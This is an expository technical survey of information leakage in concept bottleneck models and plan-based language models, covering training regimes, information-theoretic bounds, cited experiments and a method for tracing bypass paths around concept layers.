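# Information leakage through concept and plan bottlenecks in language models

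## Concept layers, plans and what leakage means

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first scores its input on a list of properties named by people, then computes its output from those scores. People can read the scores, which in principle account for the prediction. For example, a model judging a restaurant review might base its verdict only on "good food: yes, good service: no". Researchers have since built such layers into language models. Other systems use a plan instead of concept scores. The model first writes a plan of what to say, then generates its text from the plan.

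Information leaks when it affects a model's output but appears in neither the concept labels nor the plan. Suppose a lending model has a concept called "stable income" whose score also varies with the applicant's neighbourhood. The model's decisions will depend partly on neighbourhood, but an auditor who reads the concept layer will find no mention of it.

### The concept bottleneck model

The standard form of concept bottleneck comes from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which applies it to knee x-rays and photographs of birds. The model computes f(g(x)), where the encoder g maps an input x to k concept values and the predictor f maps those values to the output. Each training example is a triple (x, c, y) of an input, its true concept labels and the right answer. To convert an ordinary network, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k units and add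 a penalty that trains each unit to match its own concept.

*Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) attaches a concept layer to a pretrained language model. Given a restaurant review, the language model turns the text into a long vector, a small extra layer turns the vector into scores for concepts such as Food, Ambiance and Service, and a linear function turns the scores into a sentiment rating. *Linearly-Interpretable Concept Embedding Models for Text Analysis* (2024) uses four concepts for such reviews (good food, good ambiance, good service, good noise) and scores each as 1 if present and 0 otherwise. One sample review complains of rough staff and praises the decorations and the relaxing background music, so its concept values are 0, 1, 0, 1.

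With some invented weights, the predictor might be

score = 2 × food + 1 × ambiance + 2 × service + 0.5 × noise − 2,

with a positive verdict whenever the score is above zero. The sample review gets −0.5, so the verdict is negative, and a reader can see why: it earned nothing for food or service.

Even in this example, a label of 0 has two meanings. Service is 0 because the reviewer disliked it, while food is 0 because the reviewer never mentioned it. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on these models, points out that a zero can mean weak evidence, explicit negation or "unknown". Tan and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by labelling each concept positive, negative or unknown.

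### Independent, sequential and joint training

Koh and colleagues describe three training regimes. They differ in what the predictor sees while it learns.

- In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels, and the encoder separately learns to predict those labels from the input. The two parts meet only at test time, when the predictor has to work with the encoder's guesses. Feeding it true labels during training is known as teacher forcing.
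- In sequential training, the encoder learns first. The predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, mistakes included.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising task loss + λ × concept loss. The number λ sets how much the concept labels count. As λ approaches zero the model turns into an ordinary network that ignores concepts, and as λ grows without limit it approaches the sequential model.

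These regimes allow different amounts of leakage. A predictor trained only on true labels cannot learn to use anything else in the encoder's scores. A sequentially trained predictor can learn to use any regularity in them. Joint training allows still more leakage, because the task loss also reaches the encoder and can reshape the scores to suit the predictor.

In the bird experiment, which had 200 species and 112 concepts, the independent model misidentified 24.0% of the birds and the sequential model 24.3%. The joint model misidentified 19.9%, close to the 17.5% of an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues note that the joint model can modify the concepts to improve its predictions. Its concept scores were at least as accurate as those of the other two. Both leakage and a harmless adjustment of the scores would produce figures like these, so accuracy alone cannot show which occurred. The training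 regimes hardly differed on the x-rays.

Tan and colleagues found that joint training gave the best task scores and the best concept scores for text, and they made it their default. Joint training is therefore attractive for language, even though it leaves more room for leakage than the other training regimes.

### Soft concepts, hard concepts and intervention

An encoder normally produces a probability for each concept. The designer can round it to 0 or 1, which gives a hard concept, or pass it on unchanged, which gives a soft one. In their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues instead pass on the logit, the unbounded number from which the network computes the probability. Most of the models in the survey by Knab and colleagues use continuous values.

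Soft concept values preserve the model's uncertainty, which may itself help to predict the answer. Rounding discards that uncertainty by turning both 0.51 and 0.99 into 1. But a soft value can also carry information beyond the concept's label. If two reviews score 0.10 and 0.14 on good food, a person reads both as "no", while the predictor receives two different numbers, and the difference may track something unrelated to food. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat leakage as solely a symptom of soft labels. Knab and colleagues more cautiously describe continuous values as more prone to leakage than discrete ones. Their version is safer, since a 0 or a 1 can also depend on something other than the concept.

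An intervention sets a concept to a chosen value and observes how the output changes. Setting service to 1 in the sample review raises the score from −0.5 to 1.5 and turns the verdict positive. The edit changes only the value inside the model, not the restaurant's actual service. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced just two predicted concepts with their true values and cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. Logits make interventions awkward because no particular logit means "true". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training values for "present" and the 5th for "absent", a choice they call ad hoc.

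In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) disabled the concept "Overpriced" in a classifier of Yelp reviews, which changed its predictions for 2,726 test reviews from negative to positive. A separate language model labeled 2,162 of these reviews (79%) as clearly describing something as overpriced. For the other 564, either the labeling model missed a complaint about price or the concept's unit was responding to something else. The experiment does not show which.

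### Counting information in bits

To say how much a concept unit carries, researchers borrow two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H(X), measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0, because nobody learns anything from tossing it. Mutual information measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the notation of *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory* (2023),

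I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B),

where H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known.

Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result. If the friend is always right, the report gives 1 bit of information about the coin. If the friend is right nine times in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the report gives 0.53 bits. If the friend answers at random, the report gives none. Conditional mutual information, I(A;B|C), is the number of bits that B adds about A for someone who already knows C.

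Now let the friend tell a second person, who did not see the coin. However cleverly the second person reasons, they cannot know more about the toss than the friend's report contained. This is the data processing inequality, which Venkataramanan (2015), in *Channel Coding Converse*, states for any three variables that form a chain. For a bottleneck the chain is X → Z → Ŷ, where X is the input, Z is whatever the concept units actually hold and Ŷ is the model's output. The arrows mean that once Z is known, X has no further bearing on Ŷ. Then

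I(X;Ŷ) ≤ I(X;Z).

The proof is short. The information that Z and Ŷ together carry about X splits up in two ways:

I(X;Z) + I(X;Ŷ|Z) = I(X;Ŷ) + I(X;Z|Ŷ).

The chain makes the second term on the left zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X;Ŷ) is at most I(X;Z).

Four hard concepts have 16 possible combinations, so a verdict computed from them alone can contain at most 4 bits of information about the review. Four soft concepts have no such limit, since four real numbers can in principle distinguish any number of reviews. The inequality applies only if the input affects the output solely through the concepts. It also limits the amount of information but not its subject, so the 4 bits might be about food and service or about the city where the reviewer lives.

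A concept set is complete if I(Y;X|C) = 0, where X is the input, Y the right answer and C the true concept labels. Completeness therefore depends on the task and the list of concepts, not on the model. Suppose a diner approves of a meal exactly when the food is good and the price is fair, and each of these is independently true with probability 1/2. Every review reports both, but the only concept is good food. This label determines the verdict when the food is bad, but when the food is good the verdict also depends on the price, so 1 bit is missing. The food is good half the time, so I(Y;X|C) = 0.5 bits. Adding a concept for fair price reduces this to zero.

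Without that concept, the designer can either accept wrong verdicts or let information about price through the layer unlabelled. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in real data, that accurate models therefore need some leakage, and that suitable training can keep interventions working despite it. This supports building such models, but it is less reassuring to someone who has to judge one by reading its concept layer, because the half bit about price, though useful, does not appear in the labels.

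### Where a concept layer or a plan sits in a language model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Within each layer, attention lets the vector at one position take in information from other positions, so the vector for "it" in "the soup was cold and it cost a fortune" can include information from "soup". The resulting vector at each position is called the hidden state. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a summary of the token and its context. The output head multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The model is more likely to produce tokens with higher logits.

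A concept layer sits between the hidden state and the output head. In *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) describe the concept layer that their company, Guide Labs, uses in its model Steerling-8B. The layer computes an activation for each concept, multiplies it by that concept's learned vector, and adds up the results. The output head receives this sum instead of the hidden state, so the hidden state has no direct path to the logits.

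The sum has two parts, though, one from "known" concepts, which are labelled in the training data, and one from a usually much larger number of "unknown" concepts, which start out unlabelled. Predicting the next word of arbitrary text depends on grammar, spelling, facts, tone and much else, and nobody has a complete set of concepts for it. Sun and colleagues had the same problem when they moved from classifying text to generating it, so they placed unlabelled units alongside the labelled ones.

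A plan comes earlier in the process. When asked for a restaurant review, a system might first produce the plan "praise the decorations, complain about the staff, end politely" and then pass it to the part that writes the review. Often one language model does both jobs. The plan is then more text in the model's context, and the model can attend to both the plan and the original request as it writes.

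### Surplus information and bypass

Information can leak inside the labelled part of a model or around it. Surplus information leaks inside the labelled part. For example, the good-service unit has the right name and usually the right value, but its score is also slightly higher for reviews that mention wine, and the predictor has learned to use this difference. An early study of leakage, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), looked for this kind of leakage in models of x-rays and birds. A plan can also carry surplus information if its wording depends on something it never states and the writing part responds to that wording.

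A bypass is a path that avoids the labelled part. Espinosa Zarlenga writes a predictor with a bypass as f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ĉ is the concept values and ψ(x) is another, unconstrained representation of the input. The unlabelled units of Sun and colleagues are a bypass. So is a residual, which also passes the output head whatever part of the hidden state the concept units fail to reconstruct. For a plan, the obvious bypass is the original request, if the part of the model that writes the answer still has access to it.

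Koh and colleagues discussed this design in 2020 under the name "side channel". It helps when the concept set is incomplete, but it undermines interventions because the side channel may contain its own version of the concept being edited. If the restaurant predictor has access to the full review, the words about rough staff can still lower the score after someone sets service to 1.

Surplus information and bypasses need different remedies, and removing one can make the other worse. Suppose the concepts leave out the price and the designer closes every bypass. The price still helps to predict the verdict, so training will reward any concept unit that also encodes it.

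Whether inspection reveals everything that drives the output therefore comes down to two questions, which can be checked separately:

1. Does all influence of the input on the output pass through the inspected part?
2. Does the label, or the plain meaning of the plan, state all that this part carries?

The first question is whether the input can affect the output through connections that bypass the concepts. This can be checked by tracing the connections in the model's design, or by holding the concept values fixed, varying the input and seeing whether the output changes. In the notation above, the condition is I(X;Ŷ|Z) = 0. The second question is whether the concept units carry information beyond what their labels mean. The strictest condition is I(X;Z|C) = 0, which means that the units reveal nothing more about the input to someone who knows the true labels. Soft concepts will rarely meet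 that standard, because even a well-calibrated value of 0.6 shows that the review was hard to classify. Researchers have devised less strict scores to measure the excess information.

Meeting one condition is no evidence of meeting the other. A jointly trained bottleneck with soft concepts and no side channel satisfies the first by construction but may fail the second badly. A language model whose concept units carry only their labelled concepts still fails the first if there are unlabelled units alongside them. When both conditions hold exactly, the data processing inequality gives I(X;Ŷ|C) = 0, which means that, given the labels, the input provides no further information about the output. Even then, the labels do not explain how the encoder arrived at them. For example, they might show that the model marked the service in a review as bad, but not which words led it to do so.

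## How a labelled unit comes to carry unlabelled information

Suppose a concept C and an output Y are independent fair coins, so knowing one gives no information about the other. A model has a single unit labelled C, which produces these values:

| C | Y | Unit's value | Rounded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Rounding the unit's value, Z, recovers C every time, but all four values differ, so the exact value also gives Y. Here I(C;Y) = 0 bits and I(Z;Y) = 1 bit. Someone inspecting the layer would read both 0.9 and 0.8 as "C is present" and conclude that the model predicts Y from C, which is impossible because C and Y are independent.

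A predictor has to be flexible to use this code. Y runs 0, 1, 0, 1 from the lowest value to the highest, so a predictor with a single cut-off gets at most three of the four cases right, while a small neural network can learn all four. With two units, even a linear predictor may be enough. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) describes an animal classifier with the concepts "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the labels cannot distinguish them. But if the encoder scores fur slightly higher than tail for cats and slightly lower for dogs, a linear predictor can identify the animal by subtracting one score from the other.

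Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes task leakage, where a unit carries more information about the output than its true label does, from inter-concept leakage, where the extra information is about another concept. The coin unit is an example of task leakage.

### Why joint training rewards a hidden code

The concept loss on a single example is usually −log₂ of the probability that the unit gave to the true label, and joint training multiplies this loss by λ. A unit that always gave 0.9 for C = 1 and 0.1 for C = 0 would have an average concept loss of 0.152 bits. The unit in the table averages 0.237 bits because it is less confident half the time. The code therefore adds 0.085 bits to the concept loss, but it reduces the predictor's uncertainty about Y from 1 bit to 0. Joint training will favour the code when λ × 0.085 is less than 1, so when λ is below about 11.8.

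A finer code adds less concept loss. If the unit used 0.9 and 0.899 instead of 0.9 and 0.8, and likewise 0.1 and 0.101, the extra concept loss would be about 0.0008 bits, and λ would have to exceed 1,200 before the code raised the total loss. Real predictors cannot use arbitrarily small differences, so a large λ does reduce leakage in practice. Havasi and colleagues give the same explanation without the arithmetic. The concept scores get slightly worse while the output gets much better, and a λ below 1 favours leakage further.

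In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues tested the effect on knee x-rays, with λ = 1. For each of ten concepts, they trained models with only that concept and compared them with a predictor that received the concept's true label. A model that relies on the concept alone should do about as well as this predictor. The table gives the typical error in the severity grade.

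| Model | Best single concept | Worst single concept | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True labels | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. Using only the tenth concept, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for predictions from that concept's true label. Its single unit must have carried a good deal of information about disease severity that the label did not contain.

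The results for the sequential and independent models are less clear. The sequential model beat the true label for nine of the ten concepts, by 0.02 to 0.09, which could indicate leakage. But the independent model also beat it for six, although its predictor was not trained on the encoder's scores. Such small gaps are weak evidence of a learned code, whereas the joint model's gaps ran from 0.11 to 0.36.

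Margeloiu and colleagues compared which concepts mattered most to each predictor on the bird photographs. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 when one set of importances fully accounts for the other and 0 when it accounts for none of it. The importances from a predictor trained on true labels had an R² of 0.47 with those from the sequential predictor and 0.24 with those from the joint one. The joint model's concept importances are therefore often a misleading guide to which features distinguish the species.

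### Right answers from the wrong part of the picture

Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a chosen unit. For "wing pattern", the maps of both the joint and the independent model covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of three mapping methods picked out the leg. Both models had scored these concepts correctly. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) reports a similar result for bill length and concludes that the models can make predictions about a part of the bird without seeing it.

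The labels probably explain much of this. In this version of the bird data, every training photograph of a species has the same 112 concept values. An encoder can therefore identify the species from its general appearance and output that species' values, without using any information from the leg.

The saliency maps are weaker evidence of leakage than the one-concept test. The independent model produced them too, so joint training cannot be the cause. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that saliency methods may not work well on concept bottlenecks. A unit can also compute the right value from the wrong parts of the image without that value containing any extra information. Still, a "leg color" unit that responds to the whole bird can easily pick up information about the rest of it.

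### Leakage without any knowledge of the task

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that training the encoder first, on concept labels alone, does not prevent leakage, so joint training is not the only cause.

Mahinpei and colleagues used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for the task of telling odd digits from even ones. The bottleneck had two units, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every four and five from the training and test images, leaving equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concept labels were then 0 for every image, so a predictor given only the labels would be right 50% of the time. They trained the encoder on these labels, froze it, and trained a second network to predict odd or even from the encoder's two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time.

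A labelled unit computes its probability from a logit, w·h + b, where h is the vector that reaches the unit and w and b are learned weights. The points where the logit is zero form a boundary between "yes" and "no", and dividing the logit by the length of w gives the distance from that boundary. The probability therefore shows how far an input lies from the boundary as well as which side it is on. A handwritten 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so the "is 4" unit might give the 9 a probability of 0.01 and the 0 a probability of 0.0001. Both probabilities mean "no", but the difference between them helps to tell an odd digit from an even one.

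Mahinpei and colleagues found this pattern in their data. The first principal component, the direction along which the images vary most, alone predicts whether a digit is odd or even with 86% accuracy. The "is 4" score correlated with this component at −0.72, and the "is 5" score at −0.67.

Lockhart and colleagues reproduced the effect with four clusters of points on a plane, at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is whether a point belongs to the upper or the lower pair. The output is 0, 1, 0, 1 from bottom to top, so the concept label is useless for predicting it. The encoder learns a line separating the two pairs without seeing the output. Its score rises with height, so each cluster gets a different score, in the same order as 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 in the coin example. These scores predicted the output with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% after rounding. In a version of the digit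 test, the figures were 67.3% and 50.5%.

None of these tests used text, but the mechanism does not require images. In a language model, h is the hidden state, and a "good food" score can vary with anything about the review that shifts h along w.

How much leaks this way depends on the design. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the data had two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. The true concept labels predicted the output with 74.5% accuracy. An encoder trained first, with unbounded outputs, raised this to 95.9%, close to the 99.3% of a network that used the features directly. Restricting the encoder's outputs to between 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 89.5%. The data and concepts were the same throughout, so a high score from a concept bottleneck is poor evidence that its concepts suit the task.

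### A missing concept

Mahinpei and colleagues next examined what happens when the concept list is incomplete. They drew three independent numbers, x, y and z, and computed seven input features from them. The three concepts were whether each number was positive, and the task was to predict whether at least two of them were. They then trained a joint model with units for only the x and y concepts.

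The two true labels determine the answer when they agree. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the answer depends entirely on z. The labels therefore lack 0.5 bits of information about the answer, and the best possible accuracy from them is 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues also report the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The labels disagree in half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases, so a quarter of the pairs are ties, and the best possible AUC is 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. A network trained on the true labels reached exactly these figures.

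The joint model reached an AUC of 0.999, and its accuracy stayed above 90% for every λ up to 0.1. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as this kind of excess over the best accuracy the true concepts allow. The model had no bypass, so the information about z must have passed through the units labelled x and y. Each of those units predicted whether z was positive with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a unit that carried only its own concept would have scored 0.5.

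Mahinpei and colleagues added a spare unlabelled unit, which might have absorbed the missing concept z, but the labelled units still predicted z with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. Over repeated runs, the spare unit predicted z with an AUC of 0.4 ± 0.4, and Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that it does not consistently align with the missing concept. However, the wide spread could also mean that the unit picked up z in many runs, in one direction or the other. Nothing in training fixes the sign of an unlabelled unit, and an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means that the unit tracks z with the sign reversed.

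### Decorrelated units and random concepts

Concept whitening removes the correlations between units during training and rotates them so that chosen units line up with chosen concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to the task of telling whether a digit from 1 to 6 is below 4. They aligned one unit with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left out "is 3". Most runs aligned only one of the two concepts well, so they examined a run that had aligned both. A small test network could still identify any of the three concepts from any single unit with over 95% accuracy.

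They give two reasons. First, each "unit" in this model is a grid of numbers, but the standard purity checks reduce the grid to a single number. Second, uncorrelated variables can still depend on each other. If U is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, U and U² have zero correlation, yet U determines U². The test shows what the grids contained, but not how much of it the model used, because the model's last layer received only one pooled average from each grid. The weights in that layer were still misleading. The unit for "is 1" had a weight of 0.874 and the unit for "is 2" had a weight of 0.056, although the two concepts matter equally to the task.

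The last experiment used concepts with no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 and cut the space of possible images with random planes. Each plane defined a concept, labelled 1 for images on one side and 0 for images on the other. They then predicted whether the digit was odd or even, either from these labels or from an encoder's probabilities.

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from hard concepts | Accuracy from soft concepts |
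|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that leakage may always be an issue, whatever form the concepts take. The column for soft concepts supports this, since the probabilities always did better than the labels, by up to 14 points. The column for hard concepts does not show surplus information in the strict sense, because those concepts carried nothing beyond their labels. The labels themselves were informative about the digit, as a large enough set of yes-or-no facts about an image usually is. This still matters to an auditor, who may see a hundred harmless labels and fail to notice that together they identify something sensitive.

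### Separating the causes

Distance from the boundary alone can cause leakage. In the digit test, the encoder never had access to the task, so nothing in its training rewarded encoding the answer. How much leaks this way depends on whether the variation a score happens to preserve is related to the output.

Joint training also gives units an incentive to carry unlabelled information. In the experiment with the missing concept, x and z were independent, so a unit that measured only how far x was from zero would have carried no information about z. Yet the units had an AUC of 0.75 for z, and the obvious explanation is the reward in the joint loss. Training the same model sequentially for comparison would have settled the matter, but Mahinpei and colleagues did not do this.

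Missing concepts increase the reward for leakage. When the model had units for all three concepts, the units for x and y predicted z with AUCs of 0.64 and 0.66. Leaving out the unit for z raised these to 0.75 and 0.74. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) treats an insufficient concept set as the cause of leakage, but the model with all three concepts leaked too. If the encoder made no mistakes, a complete set would leave the predictor with little use for surplus information, but it would not keep that information out of the scores. Automatically generated concept lists do not reliably fill the gaps. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models using them still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that the lists leave out something useful.

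*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) reports another theory, that leakage occurs because the bottleneck is small compared with the input. Havasi and colleagues add that most encoders score each concept separately, so they cannot express that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. A predictor can learn this relationship from soft scores, but if it receives only 0s and 1s, it may get impossible combinations.

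All these causes operate because standard training does nothing to stop them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain this using mutual information in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. The concept loss increases I(Z;C), so each unit contains its concept, but nothing in the loss reduces I(Z;X|C), so the unit may also contain other information about the input. They note that, in the worst case, a single unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the training objective. To prevent this, they propose adding a penalty on I(Z;X|C).

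### Why high concept accuracy does not rule out leakage

Concept accuracy is the share of cases in which a score falls on the correct side of 0.5. It ignores how far the score is from 0.5, which is where a soft score holds its surplus information. The coin unit is 100% accurate. So is any encoder in the digit test that keeps both scores below 0.5, because the correct answer in that test is always "no". In Mahinpei and colleagues' model with all three concepts, each unit predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.9995 and the other two with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.67.

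Concept accuracy also does not distinguish designs that allow leakage from designs that restrict it. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) measured a concept accuracy on the bird photographs of 95.20% for a model with soft concepts and 95.15% for one with hard concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of the unlabelled information an accurate soft unit might carry: a model that has to recognise men could encode the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

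Requiring scores to reflect the encoder's uncertainty correctly would not solve the problem either. Lockhart and colleagues built a data set in which the concept cannot be determined whenever the output is 0. The encoder correctly gives a score of about 0.5 in those cases, and a predictor can learn that 0.5 means "output 0". Accuracy on this task was 99.7% with soft scores and 51.9% with rounded scores.

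For hard concepts, accuracy limits leakage. A hard unit that is always right is identical to its label, so a unit can carry extra information only through its errors. In the earlier diner example, a "good food" unit could output 1 only when the food is good and the price is fair. The verdict would then always be right, but the unit would be wrong about the food a quarter of the time.

A hard unit that is wrong only 5% of the time can still carry up to 0.29 bits of information beyond its label. Across the 112 bird concepts, that adds up to as much as 32 bits, while identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6. This is an upper limit, and ordinary prediction errors would use little of it. Joint training can reward the encoder for using more, so 95% accuracy on hard concepts does not guarantee that a jointly trained model is free of leakage.

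## Finding the paths around a concept layer in a language model

A bypass depends on how the parts of a model connect, so a reader can look for one on paper without running the model.

### How to draw the paths

1. Write down every quantity the model computes between prompt and output: the tokens, the hidden state at each position and layer, the concept units, any unlabelled units, the logits and the chosen word.
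2. Draw an arrow from one quantity to another wherever the model uses the first to compute the second. Leave out connections that exist only during training.
3. Cross out the labelled units and every arrow into or out of them.
4. Look for routes that still lead from the prompt to the output. Each of them is a bypass.

In the restaurant model, the arrows run from the review to the hidden state, from there to the four concept units, and from the units to the score. Removing the four units disconnects the review from the score. If the designer adds a side channel from the hidden state to the score, one path still connects them after the units are removed.

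When no route survives, the labelled units form a graph cut, and I(X;Ŷ|Z) = 0 as long as the model's random choices are independent of the prompt. Here Z stands for the exact values of all the crossed-out units. An auditor who sees rounded values, or only the five strongest concepts, sees less than Z. The drawing also doesn't show how much information a route carries. A surviving route may carry almost none, so it is a reason to measure leakage but doesn't establish that leakage occurs.

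### Classifiers that predict only from concepts

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes the Text Bottleneck Model, which has the simplest diagram. The language model GPT-4 answers a written question about each concept, such as how a review describes the variety of the menu. Fixed rules turn each answer into +1, −1 or 0, and a linear layer computes the prediction from at most 30 of these scores. GPT-4 also picks out a supporting snippet of text for the reader, but the linear layer never receives it. Crossing out the scores therefore leaves no path from the text to the prediction.

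GPT-4 writes the concept list too. It looks at training texts that have the same scores but different right answers, and proposes a concept to separate them. For example, it proposed "Menu Variety" to separate a three-star review from a five-star review that both praised the food and the atmosphere. The system keeps a new concept only if it improves the predictions. On three sentiment tasks, the finished models averaged 89.6% accuracy, compared with 90.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3.5. On six other tasks, they averaged 74.5%, compared with 82.3% for the fine-tuned GPT-3.5.

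Even when a diagram of the model shows no path around the concept layer, the concept scores themselves can carry a lot of other information. Thirty scores with three possible values each can hold up to 47.5 bits. Ludan and colleagues had people score the same concepts as GPT-4, which matched them exactly 89% of the time for the median restaurant concept but only 55% of the time for the median fake-news detection concept. GPT-4 had no outside sources when it scored the fake-news concept "Fact Checking", so its score must have reflected something else, such as the article's style or what GPT-4 already knew.

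They also judged that 15% of the concepts leaked the task label, meaning that the concept is the task itself. For instance, whether a customer recommends a restaurant is nearly the same as the star rating. The concept's label is accurate and its score drives the prediction, but the interesting part of the decision now happens inside GPT-4, where the concept layer doesn't show it.

Sun and colleagues' classifier, which has the "Overpriced" concept, has no bypass either. It has the same layout as the restaurant model, with between 208 and 476 concepts depending on the data set. But class information leaks into the concepts through a step that the drawing omits because it happens only in training. Sun and colleagues first score each concept by how similar its name is to the text, then set the score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text's correct one. The training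 target for "Overpriced" is therefore zero even when a positive review complains about the price, so the unit learns something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review".

This correction raised accuracy on Yelp reviews from 93.1% to 98.1%, slightly above the 97.8% of an ordinary fine-tuned model. Sun and colleagues describe it as a way to fix inaccurate concept scores. It partly does that, but it also puts information about the correct answer into the concept labels. If they trained the classifier in the "Overpriced" experiment this way, the correction may explain some of the 564 reviews that changed class without clearly mentioning price. An auditor should therefore check both how the designers produced the concept labels and how they connected the units.

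### Residuals and concept layers at several depths

Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a bypass as scaffolding. Their method, CT-CBM, starts from an ordinary text classifier with hidden state h and computes

class scores = A·c(h) + W·h,

where c(h) is the vector of concept values and A and W are tables of weights. The second term is a residual connection that avoids the concepts. The method adds concepts in rounds. When the model without the residual reaches at least 95% of the performance of the model with it, the method treats the concept set as complete and deletes the residual. The drawing for training has a bypass, and the drawing for the finished model has none.

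An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead measured the residual's share of each decision. For a given class, this share is the absolute value of the residual's contribution divided by the sum of the absolute values of the residual's and all the concepts' contributions. If the residual adds 1 to the score and two concepts add 2 and −1, the share is 1/(1 + 2 + 1), or 25%. Anyone can compute this share from the weights and activations of a model that still has its residual.

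On AG News, a collection of news stories in four classes, CT-CBM used 12 concepts where its competitors used 41, and scored 90.6%, compared with 91.0% for the original classifier. On medical abstracts, it passed the test for completeness but still scored six points below the original classifier, 56.7% compared with 62.7%.

A weakness that matters more for leakage is that any surplus information in the concept values counts towards completeness. The test measures how well those values predict the answer, and they are soft and come from joint training. One pair of results on AG News is consistent with this concern. The units detected their concepts with an F1 score of 52.1 for one list of 12 concepts and 80.8 for another, where 100 means no missed cases and no false alarms, but task accuracy was 91.1% both times. The lists differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but if the predictions depended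 mainly on the labelled concepts, one would expect such a large change in how well the units matched them to affect accuracy. Bhan and colleagues expect the residual to draw leaked information out of the concept units during training, but in Mahinpei and colleagues' test with a missing concept, a spare unit removed only part of the leaked information.

In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach concept units at several depths instead of using one concept layer near the output. At each chosen layer, a small network turns every token's hidden state into concept values, a gate between 0 and 1 scales each value, and a weighted average over the tokens gives one summary for the layer. The classifier's head receives only these summaries, but the hidden states continue up through the model without passing through any concepts. Ranjbar and colleagues call this a prediction-path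 bottleneck and state that it doesn't force every hidden state through concepts.

In a classifier, this arrangement leaves no path around the units, because every path ends in one of the summaries. But only the units of all the layers together intercept every path. In a version built on the language model Qwen, with units at twelve layers, the last layer accounted for a third of the units' use, so inspecting that layer alone would have missed most of it.

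The units' names are less well supported. The units have no labels in training, and language models name them afterwards from the phrases that activate them most. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the names as descriptions for inspection, not as established meanings. On an emotion recognition task, setting the ten units that most supported a label to zero lowered the label's probability by 0.28, while removing ten random units lowered it by 0.001, so the head clearly relies on those units. However, the largest drop, 0.49, came from a control model with a single layer of units and none of the training terms meant to make units concept-like, so a large drop is not evidence that a unit's name is right.

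### Why text generation needs unlabelled units

A classifier chooses between a few answers, whereas a generator chooses each token from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Suppose a news generator had only four hard concepts, world, sports, business and technology, exactly one of which is on at any time. Its head would receive one of four possible inputs, so it could produce only four sets of probabilities for the next word. With sports on, it would make the same prediction after "the goalkeeper" as after "the goalkeeper dropped the", so its output would be a random string of words common in sports reports.

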